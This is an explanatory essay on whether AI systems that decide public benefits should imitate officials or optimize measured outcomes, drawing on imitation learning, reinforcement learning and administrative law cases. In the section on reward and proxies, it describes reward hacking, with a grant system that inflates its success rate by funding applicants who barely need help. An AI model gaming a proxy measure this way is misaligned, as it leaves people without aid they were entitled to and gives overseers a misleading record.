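# Should AI that decides for a public official reproduce the official's reasoning or optimize outcomes?

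## Delegated decisions and the two ways to train a system to make them

Automated decision-making in government is the use of computer systems to make, or help to make, decisions that the law assigns to public officials: who receives a benefit, which visa application gets a closer look, which family gets the only free flat. The older systems work through rules that a programmer wrote out. Newer ones rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data and the rules come out of the fitting. Some now rely on large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes ordinary text. In 2024 the UK's National Audit Office found that 70% of the government bodies it surveyed were piloting AI or planning to use it, a figure that Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, put before a conference of government lawyers. (Lord Sales sits on the UK Supreme Court.)

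A public body that delegates decisions to an AI system must decide what the system should aim for. One option is procedural fidelity, which means weighing what a legitimate human decision-maker would weigh, in a way that decision-maker could defend. The other is outcome optimization, which means choosing whatever action best achieves a specified, measured result. In many cases both aims lead to the same decision. When they don't, the aim engineers chose when they set up the training can determine, for example, who gets a flat.

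### Discretion, and handing it over

Discretion is the legal power to choose among several lawful decisions. Many official decisions involve none. If the law grants a fixed pension to everyone above a certain age, the official only has to check a date of birth. A dispute over grammar schools shows what discretion involves. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, in the north of England, dropped its predecessor's plan to end selection by ability in all its secondary schools. The Education Secretary directed the council to go ahead with the plan anyway. The council won in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC*. Lord Diplock said that both courses were lawfully open to the council, and that the minister's strong preference for one did not make the other unreasonable. He described discretion as a right to choose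 between courses of action "upon which there is room for reasonable people to hold differing opinions".

Two officers can decide the same discretionary case differently and both be legally correct, so "accuracy" has no obvious meaning for a system that makes such decisions until someone specifies what it should match. By contrast, a model that reads X-rays can, at least in principle, be checked against whether the bone is broken.

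Legislatures grant officials discretion because they can't settle every detail beforehand, a point Sales makes about Acts of Parliament by quoting a standard textbook. Legislatures also limit that discretion by requiring officials to take certain matters into account.

When a legislature gives an official discretion, it delegates a decision. Handing that decision to a system delegates it again, which the law does not automatically allow. A person whom a statute names as the decision-maker generally may not pass the decision to someone else, because the responsibility would go with it. English law relaxes this rule for ministers. Under the Carltona doctrine, named after a 1943 case, a department's authorised officials may decide in the minister's name. Sales warns against assuming that the doctrine covers software, since the legislators who wrote most statutes did not have software in mind.

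Some legislatures have addressed the point expressly, in different ways. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make a benefit decision in place of an officer, provided that an officer (or a contractor, for decisions that contractors may make) is responsible for the computer's operation. Australia's *National Health Act 1953* lets the minister use computer programs wherever the minister "may or must" take administrative action, and the word "may" seems to cover discretionary choices. By contrast, Germany's administrative procedure act, the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor any margin of judgement. Elsewhere the question is open. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review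 automated decision-making by government* (2026). The Law Commission for England and Wales included a project on it in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). The trade publication Local Government Lawyer quotes the commission's reason, which is that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and judicial review (a court's check on whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one) fits automated decisions badly.

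Delegation also comes in degrees. An officer may read a system's recommendation and then decide, or a system may decide thousands of cases while a human monitors the totals. Whether the system reproduces the official's reasoning or optimizes outcomes matters most when the system makes the decision itself. It also matters when an officer decides, because the recommendation depends on which aim the system was trained for.

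### One grant, two applicants

Suppose a legislature funds a hardship grant "to prevent homelessness" and requires the deciding officer to consider severity of need. The officer has two eligible applicants but money for only one grant. Suppose also, generously, that everyone knows the following numbers are correct.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stable housing after six months, without the grant | 0.10 | 0.40 |
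| The same chance with the grant | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Gain from the grant | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| How often officers choose this applicant in such cases | 80% | 20% |

A is in greater need. B stands to gain more. Officers usually choose A, and a system that optimizes the gain chooses B.

### What "reproducing the official's reasoning" can mean

People who want a system to reason as an official does may mean any of four things, and a system can do one of them and fail at the other three.

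The most modest approach is to repeat past decisions. The system gives the grant to A because officers mostly did, which doesn't show why they did. This can predict decisions very well. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) used records of more than 12,000 households that sought help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers had no formula to follow. They trained models to predict which service each household received and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen household that got the service above one that didn't (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Their best models scored between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the service. Even very short decision trees, a few yes-or-no questions long, reached 0.87 for transitional housing, the longer and more intensive kind of help. One of those trees assigned transitional housing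 to households with a male head, an income of no more than $666.50 a month, and either an earlier call to the hotline or a head younger than 23. A caseworker would not give that rule as the reason for a decision. The researchers suspect that "male" stands in for things like disability, addiction and mental illness, which caseworkers may have been weighing but which the rule leaves out.

A more ambitious reading asks for the weight that officials give to each factor. Imagine that officers score each applicant by adding up need and expected gain, each multiplied by some weight, and then pick the higher score. If need is the chance of lacking stable housing without a grant, A scores 0.90 on need and B scores 0.60. Choosing A then shows only that

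$$0.90\,w_{need} + 0.20\,w_{gain} > 0.60\,w_{need} + 0.35\,w_{gain},$$

which comes down to need having more than half the weight of gain. A great many weightings satisfy that, and it takes other cases, with other mixtures of need and gain, to narrow them down. Inverse reinforcement learning is the family of methods that does this, inferring from an expert's behaviour a scoring rule that would account for it. Its attraction is that the weights carry over to combinations of facts that no officer has yet seen.

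It is still a form of copying, though. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a blog post on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines a well-known 2004 version of the method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. (AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) Christiano observes that the method never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk in their conduct that the chosen features can measure. If officers favor applicants who write tidy letters, and tidiness is among the features, the system learns to give weight to tidiness too.

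A system can also produce reasons similar to an official's. A language model can write a decision letter for applicant A that reads like an officer's, mentioning the weeks in a car and the lack of family nearby, whether or not those facts produced the choice. Stated reasons are faithful if they produced the decision, and fluent prose is no evidence that they did. Judges face the same problem with human officials. Sales describes a marked resistance in the courts to new reasons that a decision-maker offers after someone has brought a challenge, because even an official acting in good faith may tailor them to the challenge.

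Procedural fidelity refers to the last of the four readings, in which the system weighs what a lawful official ought to weigh. Past decisions are evidence of that standard but do not define it. If officers had quietly marked down applicants with foreign surnames for years, a system meant to repeat their decisions or their weights should mark them down too, but a system with procedural fidelity must not. This reading is also the hardest of the four to train for, because archives do not record which factors should have counted.

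Procedural fidelity does not automatically favour A, because the invented statute requires the officer to consider severity of need but not to fund whoever is neediest. An officer who examines A's situation closely, then gives the money to B because it would do much more there, has considered need, and one officer in five does something like this.

### Training by imitation

Imitation learning means training a system to predict and repeat what human decision-makers did in recorded cases. Write $x$ for the facts of a case and $a$ for an action, such as "fund A". A policy, written $\pi(a \mid x)$, gives each available action a probability in light of the facts. With $n$ recorded cases, where officers facing facts $x_i$ took action $a_i$, training looks for the policy that maximizes

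$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid x_i).$$

Training makes the officers' actual choices as probable as possible under the policy. The logarithm turns the probability of the whole record, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum that is easier to handle. It also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss on a case is 0.22 if the policy gave the officer's choice a probability of 0.8, but 4.6 if it gave that choice a probability of 0.01.

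For cases like A and B, let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives to funding A. The average score per case is $0.8 \log p + 0.2 \log(1-p)$, which peaks at exactly $p = 0.8$. A well-trained imitator therefore matches the officers' frequencies, but neither way of turning those frequencies into decisions quite reproduces what the officers did. If the imitator draws at random with those odds, it decides some people's housing by chance, and it agrees with the officer only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$) if the officers' variation has no pattern for it to detect. If it always takes the more likely action, agreement rises to 80%, but applicants in B's position never get the grant, whereas officers funded one in five of them.

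The 80% is also ambiguous. Every officer might pick A four times in five, depending on details that never reached the file. Or four officers in five might always pick A, while the fifth has a considered view that the grant should go where it helps most. Unless the record shows who decided, the training data look the same either way, and the imitator learns the same 0.8 probability of picking A.

### Training on outcomes

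Outcome optimization drops the officers' choices and looks at what happens to people. Let $Y(a)$ be the result that would follow if the agency took action $a$. The system estimates the expected result for each available action and takes the action with the highest:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) \mid x\,].$$

Let $Y$ be the number of the two applicants who have stable housing after six months. Funding A gives an expected count of $0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70$, and funding B gives $0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85$, so the system funds B. Over a hundred such pairs, the expected number of people in stable housing is fifteen higher than if the system had funded A each time.

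This amounts to ranking people by how much they would gain from help. Sharma and Wilder (2024) show why in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*. The average result under any policy equals the average if nobody received help, plus the share of people helped times the average gain among them. The average without help is the same for every policy, and two policies with the same budget help the same share of people, so their results can differ only through the average gain among those helped.

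The difficulty is that nobody ever sees both values of $Y(a)$ for the same person, because A either got the grant or didn't. A randomized trial hands out help by chance, so researchers can compare similar groups with and without it. Ordinary records don't allow this comparison, because officers picked the recipients for reasons that may also affect who finds housing, and some of those reasons never reached the file. Statisticians call this confounding. Outcome optimization therefore needs results of a kind that agencies seldom collect, while imitation needs only a record of decisions.

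Many agencies settle for an easier prediction, how badly each person would fare without help, and serve those with the worst prospects. Sharma and Wilder call this risk-based targeting. In the example, an agency using it would compare 0.10 with 0.40 and fund A. Risk-based targeting doesn't copy anyone's judgement or estimate whether the grant does any good. It is still easy to mistake for either of the other two approaches, because its choices match those of most officers and it uses an outcome model.

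### Reward, proxy and reward hacking

Developers often train for outcomes by reinforcement learning (RL). They let the system act, score each action or its result, and adjust the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is the reward. For the hardship grant it might be the number of applicants in stable housing at six months, and the system then learns to maximize expected reward. (Developers can also attach rewards to the steps of a system's reasoning, which is a different idea with its own literature.)

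Stable housing at six months is a measurable proxy for the actual goal, preventing homelessness. A family can lose its home in month seven, or tell the follow-up caller that all is well while sleeping on a friend's sofa. Ought, a research organisation that works on AI for reasoning, says such proxies fail to separate things that seem good from things that are good.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure in ways that defeat its purpose. Suppose the department rewards the system for the share of *grant recipients* who have stable housing at six months. This measure ignores how much the grant improved each recipient's chances. The system would therefore favor an applicant whose chance of stable housing rises from 0.95 to 0.96 with the grant. Its reported success rate would be very high, but the grants would make almost no difference.

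### Language models get both

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems, even if few people called it that, with image classifiers copying human labellers and translation systems copying human translators. Christiano named reinforcement learning as the main exception. Developers now train most language models in both ways. They first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which is the imitation formula above with $x$ as the text so far and $a$ as the next fragment. Usually they then train it to imitate examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from people's ratings, other models, or automatic checks such as whether a program runs.

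A language model's training aims at neither the officer's judgement nor good outcomes in this decision. The writing it imitated came from people in general rather than hardship officers, and its rewards came from ratings and passed tests that took no account of anyone's housing. It will still choose between A and B if given their files. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, put a similar choice to eight models, all now old, asking which of two households should get transitional housing. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of returning to homelessness, each leaned consistently one way. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk household, and the other seven favoured the lower-risk one. An agency that had switched suppliers could have reversed its priorities without anyone deciding to.

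The two methods can also be deliberately combined. Ought sketches a system for business decisions that imitates what a careful human would choose in advance and uses predicted long-term results only to pick among options that look about equally good. In the grant example, such a system would fund B only if officers would have found the case close.

### Why neither choice is obviously a malfunction

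An engineer who inspects the two systems will find no fault in either. The imitator matches the official's record by making the more likely choice, and the optimizer's calculation is correct.

The statute doesn't settle the matter either. Its stated purpose is to prevent homelessness, and B's grant prevents more of it. But it also requires attention to severity of need, and A's need is more severe, with nine chances in ten of having no stable home. Preferring A doesn't require unusual values. Since B's gain is 1.75 times A's, an improvement in A's prospects only has to matter a little under twice as much as the same improvement in B's. Real programmes can require a stronger preference for the worst off. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a cash transfer programme in Kenya and found that choosing recipients purely by deprivation made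 sense, on standard measures of social welfare, only for a planner with extremely redistributive preferences. Their finding leaves open how much a planner should care about the worst off. Sharma and Wilder's results mostly favour targeting by gain where the gain is predictable, but they allow that people whose aims are not about consequences may do better to target vulnerability directly.

Established practice is divided in the same way. Pokharel and colleagues point out in *Street-Level AI* that homelessness services in the United States put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often prioritizes whoever will improve most. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 458 members of the public chose between pairs of homeless households. The choices fell into two clusters, one favouring households at higher risk and the other favouring those at lower risk. The same official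 sometimes faces both demands. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Rank?* that policy often requires frontline workers to prioritize the most vulnerable, while the workers are judged on results that favour helping whoever would benefit most.

The St. Louis caseworkers seem to have done some of each. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel and colleagues looked at households for which the short rules predicted emergency shelter but caseworkers chose transitional housing. These households were less vulnerable than others with the same prediction. They also gained more from the upgrade than a random selection would have, according to the researchers' estimates, which the caseworkers did not have. If that is right, the caseworkers' reasoning already included a concern for results, and a system that copied it well enough would sometimes fund B.

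The legislature could have settled the question by drafting the statute more carefully. If the statute had ordered the officer to fund the applicant in greatest need, choosing B would be a plain error. If it had ordered the officer to house as many people as possible, choosing A would be. Either order would have left the officer little discretion. Under the statute as it stands, nobody can tell a sound system from a faulty one by which applicant it picked. They would have to know what went into the choice. If developers give an optimizer only housing gains, it never weighs severity of need, even when it picks A.

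## What the law requires an official to weigh

A department that let such an optimizer award its hardship grants would be acting unlawfully, even when the money went to the neediest applicant, because the statute requires the officer to consider severity of need and nobody would have done so. Under what English lawyers call the doctrine of relevant considerations, an official must consider the matters that the statute expressly or implicitly makes relevant, and must disregard those it makes irrelevant. Courts enforce the doctrine through judicial review, and Australia and the United States have their own versions.

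### Reading the factors out of a statute

The usual starting point is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A 1932 Act let local authorities license Sunday cinema showings on whatever conditions they thought fit, and the council in Wednesbury, England, barred children under fifteen, with or without an adult. A cinema company challenged the condition and lost, but Lord Greene's judgment has mattered far more than the result. In a passage quoted by CASCAIDr (2017), a social care law charity, a court first asks whether the authority took into account something it should have ignored, or ignored something it should have taken into account. If the authority passes, the court can still intervene, but only if the conclusion is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it.

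The relevant matters come from the statute that confers the power. Some are written in it, like severity of need in the hardship grant, and courts infer others from the statute's purpose. Officials must ignore hair colour even if no statute mentions it. Lord Greene used red hair as an example of something no authority could lawfully rely on, as the Oxford law professor Rebecca Williams recalls in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021).

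In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), Australia's High Court clarified which matters an official must consider. A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners. A mining company had found uranium there, and the commissioner's report gave a misleading picture of where the deposit lay. The company wrote in to correct this, but the department left the correction out of its briefing, and the minister approved the grant without seeing it. The court ruled for the company. Justice Mason held that overlooking a matter makes a decision unlawful only if the statute, properly read, required the official to consider it and the matter was important enough that it could have changed the decision. Chief Justice Gibbs added that a minister may rely on a summary, but has not considered a material fact that the summary omits.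 The same applies to software, because a model also works only from the information it is given.

American courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the leading account of this test is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). An agency normally fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise. The case concerned a 1977 order that new cars have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The safety regulator had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned automatic belts for about 99% of them, mostly belts that people could detach and leave detached. The regulator decided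 that the rule might do little for its cost of about $1 billion, and scrapped it without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Court found this unlawful. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented on another point, agreed that the agency gave no explanation for abandoning the airbag option.

### Must, may and must not

The law neither requires nor forbids officials to consider most facts about an applicant. In *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008), the House of Lords upheld a prosecutor's decision to drop a bribery investigation into British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The prosecutor had dropped it after Saudi threats to stop cooperating against terrorism. Lord Bingham observed that a decision is not unlawful merely because the official overlooked something they were allowed, but not required, to consider.

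In *R (Friends of the Earth) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court rejected a climate challenge to the government's policy in favour of a third runway. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales sorted considerations into those an official must weigh, those an official must not weigh, and those an official may weigh if they think it right. An official may lawfully ignore an optional consideration unless it is so obviously material that no reasonable official would leave it out. An officer deciding on the hardship grant must therefore weigh the severity of need and disregard a foreign surname. The officer may ask whether the applicant has a sister with a spare room, and probably has to consider the room if the sister has already offered it.

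American law has the same three groups, but it is less clear on what an agency may consider when the statute is silent. Pierce (2009), in *What Factors Can an Agency Consider in Making a Decision?*, reports that courts had long let agencies consider a logically relevant factor that Congress hadn't mentioned. Two five-to-four Supreme Court decisions in 2007 could be read as forbidding this, though Pierce argues against that reading. The question matters for machine learning because a trained model may use hundreds of features that no legislature thought of. Under the older approach, those features are lawful as long as they are logically relevant, but if agencies may not consider factors the statute leaves out, hardly any learned model could pass.

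Experienced lawyers can't always say which group a factor belongs in. Williams points out that English officials are sometimes allowed to consider cost and sometimes not, and that it isn't obvious when or why. Lawyers may therefore be unable to give an engineer a clear answer about whether an optimizer's objective can include a budget term.

### The official sets the weights

The official ordinarily decides how much weight to give a relevant factor. The leading English case is *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), in which a supermarket seeking planning permission offered to pay £6.6 million for a new road. The minister gave the offer little weight and favoured a rival's site, and the House of Lords upheld the decision. Lord Hoffmann said that a planning authority could give a material consideration whatever weight it thought fit, including none, as long as it did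 not act irrationally.

The law constrains the inputs and purpose of a decision much more tightly than its result. In the hardship grant example, the choice between A and B depends on whether need has more than half the weight of gain, so an officer who sets the ratio at 0.6 funds A and one who sets it at 0.4 funds B. A court would ordinarily let both decisions stand, because both officers considered what the statute required.

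Automation may erode this deference. Human officers seldom know how much weight they give each factor, so a judge has little to inspect. A programmer has to write criteria down, or at least choose which examples to label and how, and Williams expects courts to scrutinize choices more closely when they are explicit and technical. She considers the loss of deference a worthwhile trade-off.

### Purposes and policies

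An official can weigh all the right things and still use a power for the wrong purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), a House of Lords case, dairy farmers in south-east England had complained about the prices they got under a national milk scheme. The minister could refer such complaints to an independent committee but refused, partly because a finding for the farmers would have created pressure to act on it. Lord Reid said, in a passage Dobson quotes in *Threads of Steel*, that Parliament confers a discretion so that officials will use it to promote "the policy and objects of the Act". The judgment corrected the purpose for which the minister used his power but did not dictate the result. Eight days later, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1968), the minister announced that the complaint was going to the committee. The committee sided with the farmers, and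 the government then declined to follow its advice.

The closest thing an AI system has to a purpose is the quantity its training maximizes. The reward discussed earlier, the share of grant recipients in stable housing, steers money towards people who hardly need it. If managers chose that measure to make the department look successful, their choice raises a problem under *Padfield*, since the Act exists to prevent homelessness. If they chose it in good faith, a court might ask instead whether the system serves the Act at all. Williams cites an English decision that struck down a measure as "not rationally capable" of achieving its aim, and suggests using the same ground against feedback loops. Her example is a prediction of reoffending that leads a court to choose prison over a community sentence, which makes reoffending more likely.

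A related rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, meaning to bind themselves so tightly in advance that they no longer exercise it. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders wanted investment grants for them. The ministry refused because the cylinders cost about £20 each and its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority may apply a general rule if it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

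A computer rule with no route for exceptions can't meet that condition. A learned model is less rigid, since it can combine hundreds of facts about an applicant, but Williams thinks this is individual treatment only up to a point, and compares it with the use of the cancer drug vemurafenib. Research showed that the drug works only against tumours with a particular mutation, so doctors test each patient for the mutation before prescribing it. When a public body predicts that a person belongs in some category, usually nobody runs an equivalent test, and one may not exist.

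However, Sales notes that English judges increasingly value the consistent application of policy, and that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances recognised a right to have one's application decided under the policy the state has adopted. Computers are good at applying policies consistently, but Sales thinks the fettering rule may still confine AI in some discretionary settings to a supporting role, such as flagging cases that a human should look at closely. English courts have accepted formulas for allocating disability support partly because councils used them only as a starting point.

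### Passing the decision on

The Carltona doctrine comes from another of Lord Greene's judgments, *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a food manufacturer objected that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition its factory during the war. Lord Greene replied that ministers have far too many functions to exercise in person, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials decide. Much of this reasoning would also apply to software, since ministers still have too many cases to decide themselves and could answer to Parliament for a bad computer system as they do for a bad official. But the doctrine presupposes that somebody in the department exercised judgement in the minister's name, and it is unclear that anybody does when the system is fully automated.

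Having a human approve the AI's recommendation does not necessarily help, because an official who rubber-stamps a recommendation has handed the decision over, whether it came from a colleague or a program. Sales suggests that reliance on a system could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data.

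A public body must also understand the software it buys. Williams discusses *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), about facial recognition cameras that had produced 290 alerts, 208 of them false. Two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The Court of Appeal held that these checks did not excuse the force from finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Equality legislation placed that duty on the police, who could not delegate it. The supplier's wish to keep its training data confidential did not excuse them either.

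### Whether a decision needs a mind

A court can examine what went into a decision only if a decision was made. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, which the officer had not read, said the office would accept A$839,115.43 and described that sum as including estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest.

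Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) held that the letter had not recorded any decision about the interest. On their view, set out in AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached the conclusion it appeared to express. Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

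The majority's view probably doesn't mean that a fully automated system makes no decisions, though a broad reading would imply this. That reading would leave people with nothing to rely on and perhaps nothing to challenge. The case concerned a form letter that misstated what the officer meant, and the majority accepted that its general description of a decision might not suit every issue. The majority also thought such a mix-up was unlikely to arise very often. Kerr doubted that because human and automated work had become so closely entangled, and the doubt seems sound.

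Legislatures can get around the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's *Business Names Registration Act 2011* as an example. Section 103 of the UK's *Finance Act 2020* lets the tax authority use computers for various tasks that legislation assigns to its officers, and makes the permission retrospective. Provisions like these establish that there is a decision, but a court may still have to work out whether it was based on the right considerations.

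### What Lord Sales would have courts examine

For that inquiry, Sales proposes four matters, drawn from work by the legal scholar Marion Oswald. A court should ask whether the human decision-maker considered:

- how relevant the system's inputs are to the decision, and whether each has an explainable and justifiable link to its purpose;
- how well and how accurately the system performs in live use;
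- how important the factors outside the algorithm are to the overall decision;
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

All four questions are about the tool. The officer now has to consider whether it is fit to judge the applicant, in addition to considering the applicant.

A system's performance is hard to assess because different measures give different results. Williams imagines a system that must find 14 suns among 23 shapes. It labels seven shapes as suns and is right about four. It finds 29% of the suns (4 of 14), its "sun" labels are 57% correct (4 of 7), and it classifies 43% of all the shapes correctly (10 of 23). In cancer screening the first figure might matter most, because a missed tumour can kill. An agency that stops people's benefits on suspicion of fraud ought to care more about the second. The law has not settled which measure should determine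 whether a system's output is relevant enough to rely on.

The causal question involves the confounding problem described earlier. A model trained on officers' records may overstate the grant's effect by counting successes that would have happened anyway. An official who relies on the predicted gain without asking whether it is overstated in this way has not considered the fourth matter.

Sales then asks why Parliament listed the factors. If it wanted consistent outcomes, feeding the factors into a system may cause no difficulty. If it was thinking of fairness, dignity or morality, a system is unlikely to treat a factor as relevant in the sense Parliament meant. "Severity of need", for example, might be listed so that officers in different towns rank applicants alike, which a vulnerability score can achieve. The purpose might instead be to have another person take in the fact that a parent's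 children are sleeping in a car. Few statutes include the reason for listing a factor. Sales thinks Parliament is best placed to give the guidance but doubts that it will find the time, which leaves judges to proceed case by case.

### Proxies and missing facts

A learned model can breach the doctrine without anyone intending it. A marketing company found that HP Sauce was the top brand among people who favoured Britain leaving the EU. Williams imagines a case where a person's side in the EU referendum is somehow relevant to an official decision. A model could use sauce purchases to predict it, and might do so better than a human. Yet it would seem impermissible for an official to treat buying sauce as a consideration in itself, however accurate the prediction, because people expect a relevant factor to have some causal bearing on the matter.

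A permitted input that stands in for a forbidden one is a worse problem than the sauce, which at least stands in for a fact that the example assumes to be relevant. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes Amazon's attempt to build a model that ranked job applicants. The training résumés came mostly from men, and the model marked down any that contained the word "women's". Engineers neutralized particular terms but could not guarantee that the model wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The note extends the lesson to a statute that requires three factors. Even if the agency supplies data on all three, the model may place 99.99% of its weight on two of them or infer a fourth, prohibited factor from the rest, and a description of the training data would reveal neither fault.

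The note's further claim that nobody can know which inputs matter to a particular output goes too far. Anyone with access to the grant system could raise an applicant's severity of need, hold the rest of the file fixed, and see whether the score changes. Repeating this over several thousand files would give a fair idea of whether need affects the score. A disguised factor such as ethnicity is harder to detect, because no single input carries it and testing for it requires data on applicants' ethnicity. In *Bridges*, the police deleted the data of everyone who had not triggered an alert. This protected privacy but also removed evidence that the court thought necessary for assessing bias.

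Missing facts are a simpler problem and probably a more common one. If the application form has no field for recording that a violent ex-partner knows the applicant's address, no model trained on the forms can weigh that fact. The minister in *Peko-Wallsend* lost for much the same reason. The St. Louis decision tree may have had both faults, if "male" was a proxy for disability and addiction, which the rule left out. A language model that reads the applicant's letter at least receives the unusual fact, though it may still give it no weight.

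### How human the reasoning has to be

Under the *Tesco* rule, an official may consider a factor and give it no weight. This makes it hard to define consideration by its effects. A grant system that gives need zero weight would make the same choices as an official who thought hard about need every time and always concluded that gain mattered more. The official would have acted lawfully unless that conclusion was irrational, but we can't tell from the system's inputs and outputs whether the system did too.

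One response is that consideration happens only in a mind, so no machine can do it. The *Pintarich* majority leans towards this view, and the wording of statutes that require officials to "have regard" to something or to be "satisfied" of it also suggests it. But judges have always had to infer what an official thought about from files, letters and witness statements. *Machine Rulemaking* quotes American defenders of machine learning, who make the related point that the statute governing federal agencies has never required anyone to "peer into the minds of government administrators".

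A better response looks for the consideration earlier in the process. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat an automated decision as a process that begins when an organisation commissions the system and runs through the choice of data, testing and use to the later effects. They argue that English administrative law already treats human decisions this way. On that approach, whether the zero is lawful depends on how it came about. If officials discussed severity of need, decided for good reasons that expected gain should prevail, and instructed the developers accordingly, a court can examine how they considered need. If the zero was only a result of training, nobody considered need. Two systems with identical code could therefore differ in law, and only the records would show the difference. Cobbe and colleagues warn that the people who build and run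 systems often don't think to keep such records.

Having officials set the weights in advance works best for weights meant to apply to every case. It works less well for an applicant with unusual circumstances, because those officials have not considered that person, and the rule against fettering discretion requires someone to be willing to do so.

An optimizer can therefore satisfy the doctrine without reasoning like a caseworker. It must take severity of need as an input, weigh need against gain at a rate officials have chosen, and route unusual cases to someone who can depart from its result. Resembling lawful officials does not exempt an imitator from the doctrine, since it may have learned from their files to consider things they should have ignored, and nobody chose the weights it learned.

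The doctrine requires something closer to human reasoning when a statute uses open-ended words. Sales thinks AI is poorly suited, at least for now, to judgements such as whether a person is "of good character" or poses a "danger to the community". Nobody can list in advance all the facts that bear on someone's character, so the official has to recognise relevant facts that no one anticipated.

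## The case for reproducing the official's reasoning

An agency could often use an optimizer lawfully, as long as officials choose its weights and someone looks at the unusual cases. Many people still think the agency should use a system that weighs each case as a lawful official would. Some of their arguments come from political philosophy and public law, and are about who has the right to decide and on what terms. Others come from AI alignment, and are about the risk of losing control over a system that knows more than its overseers.

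### Power granted on certain grounds

The legislature authorizes an officer to award hardship grants only on certain grounds, including severity of need. An officer who ignores the files and funds an applicant on a coin toss acts outside that authority, even if a careful officer might have funded the same applicant.

The first premise of the authorization argument is that officials hold only the power the public has granted them through its legislature. The second is that this grant limits the grounds on which officials may decide, as well as the results they may reach. If both are true, a decision made on other grounds is not an exercise of that power, even if it turns out well.

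Lazar (2022), a philosopher, gives reasons in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* to care about how decisions are made even when the result is good. One person's power over others threatens their liberty, their standing as equals and their joint control of their own affairs, so people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. Lazar thinks good ends can sometimes outweigh these objections but can't remove them. Removing them takes limits on how the power is used and a right to use it that comes from the governed.

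Officials also act in the public's name, which gives the public a stake in their reasons. Lazar compares two people who make the same successful choices, one by following a horoscope and the other by understanding why the choices were right. The person who follows the horoscope is less self-determining, and a community that hands its decisions to a process nobody understands is less self-determining in much the same way.

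One of Lazar's examples is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of debt notices to people it classed as having been overpaid benefits. It averaged their incomes over time, so someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have earned money all year. The government had no authority to apply that rule. But Robodebt also made many errors, so the example can't show how much a lack of authority matters when the results are good.

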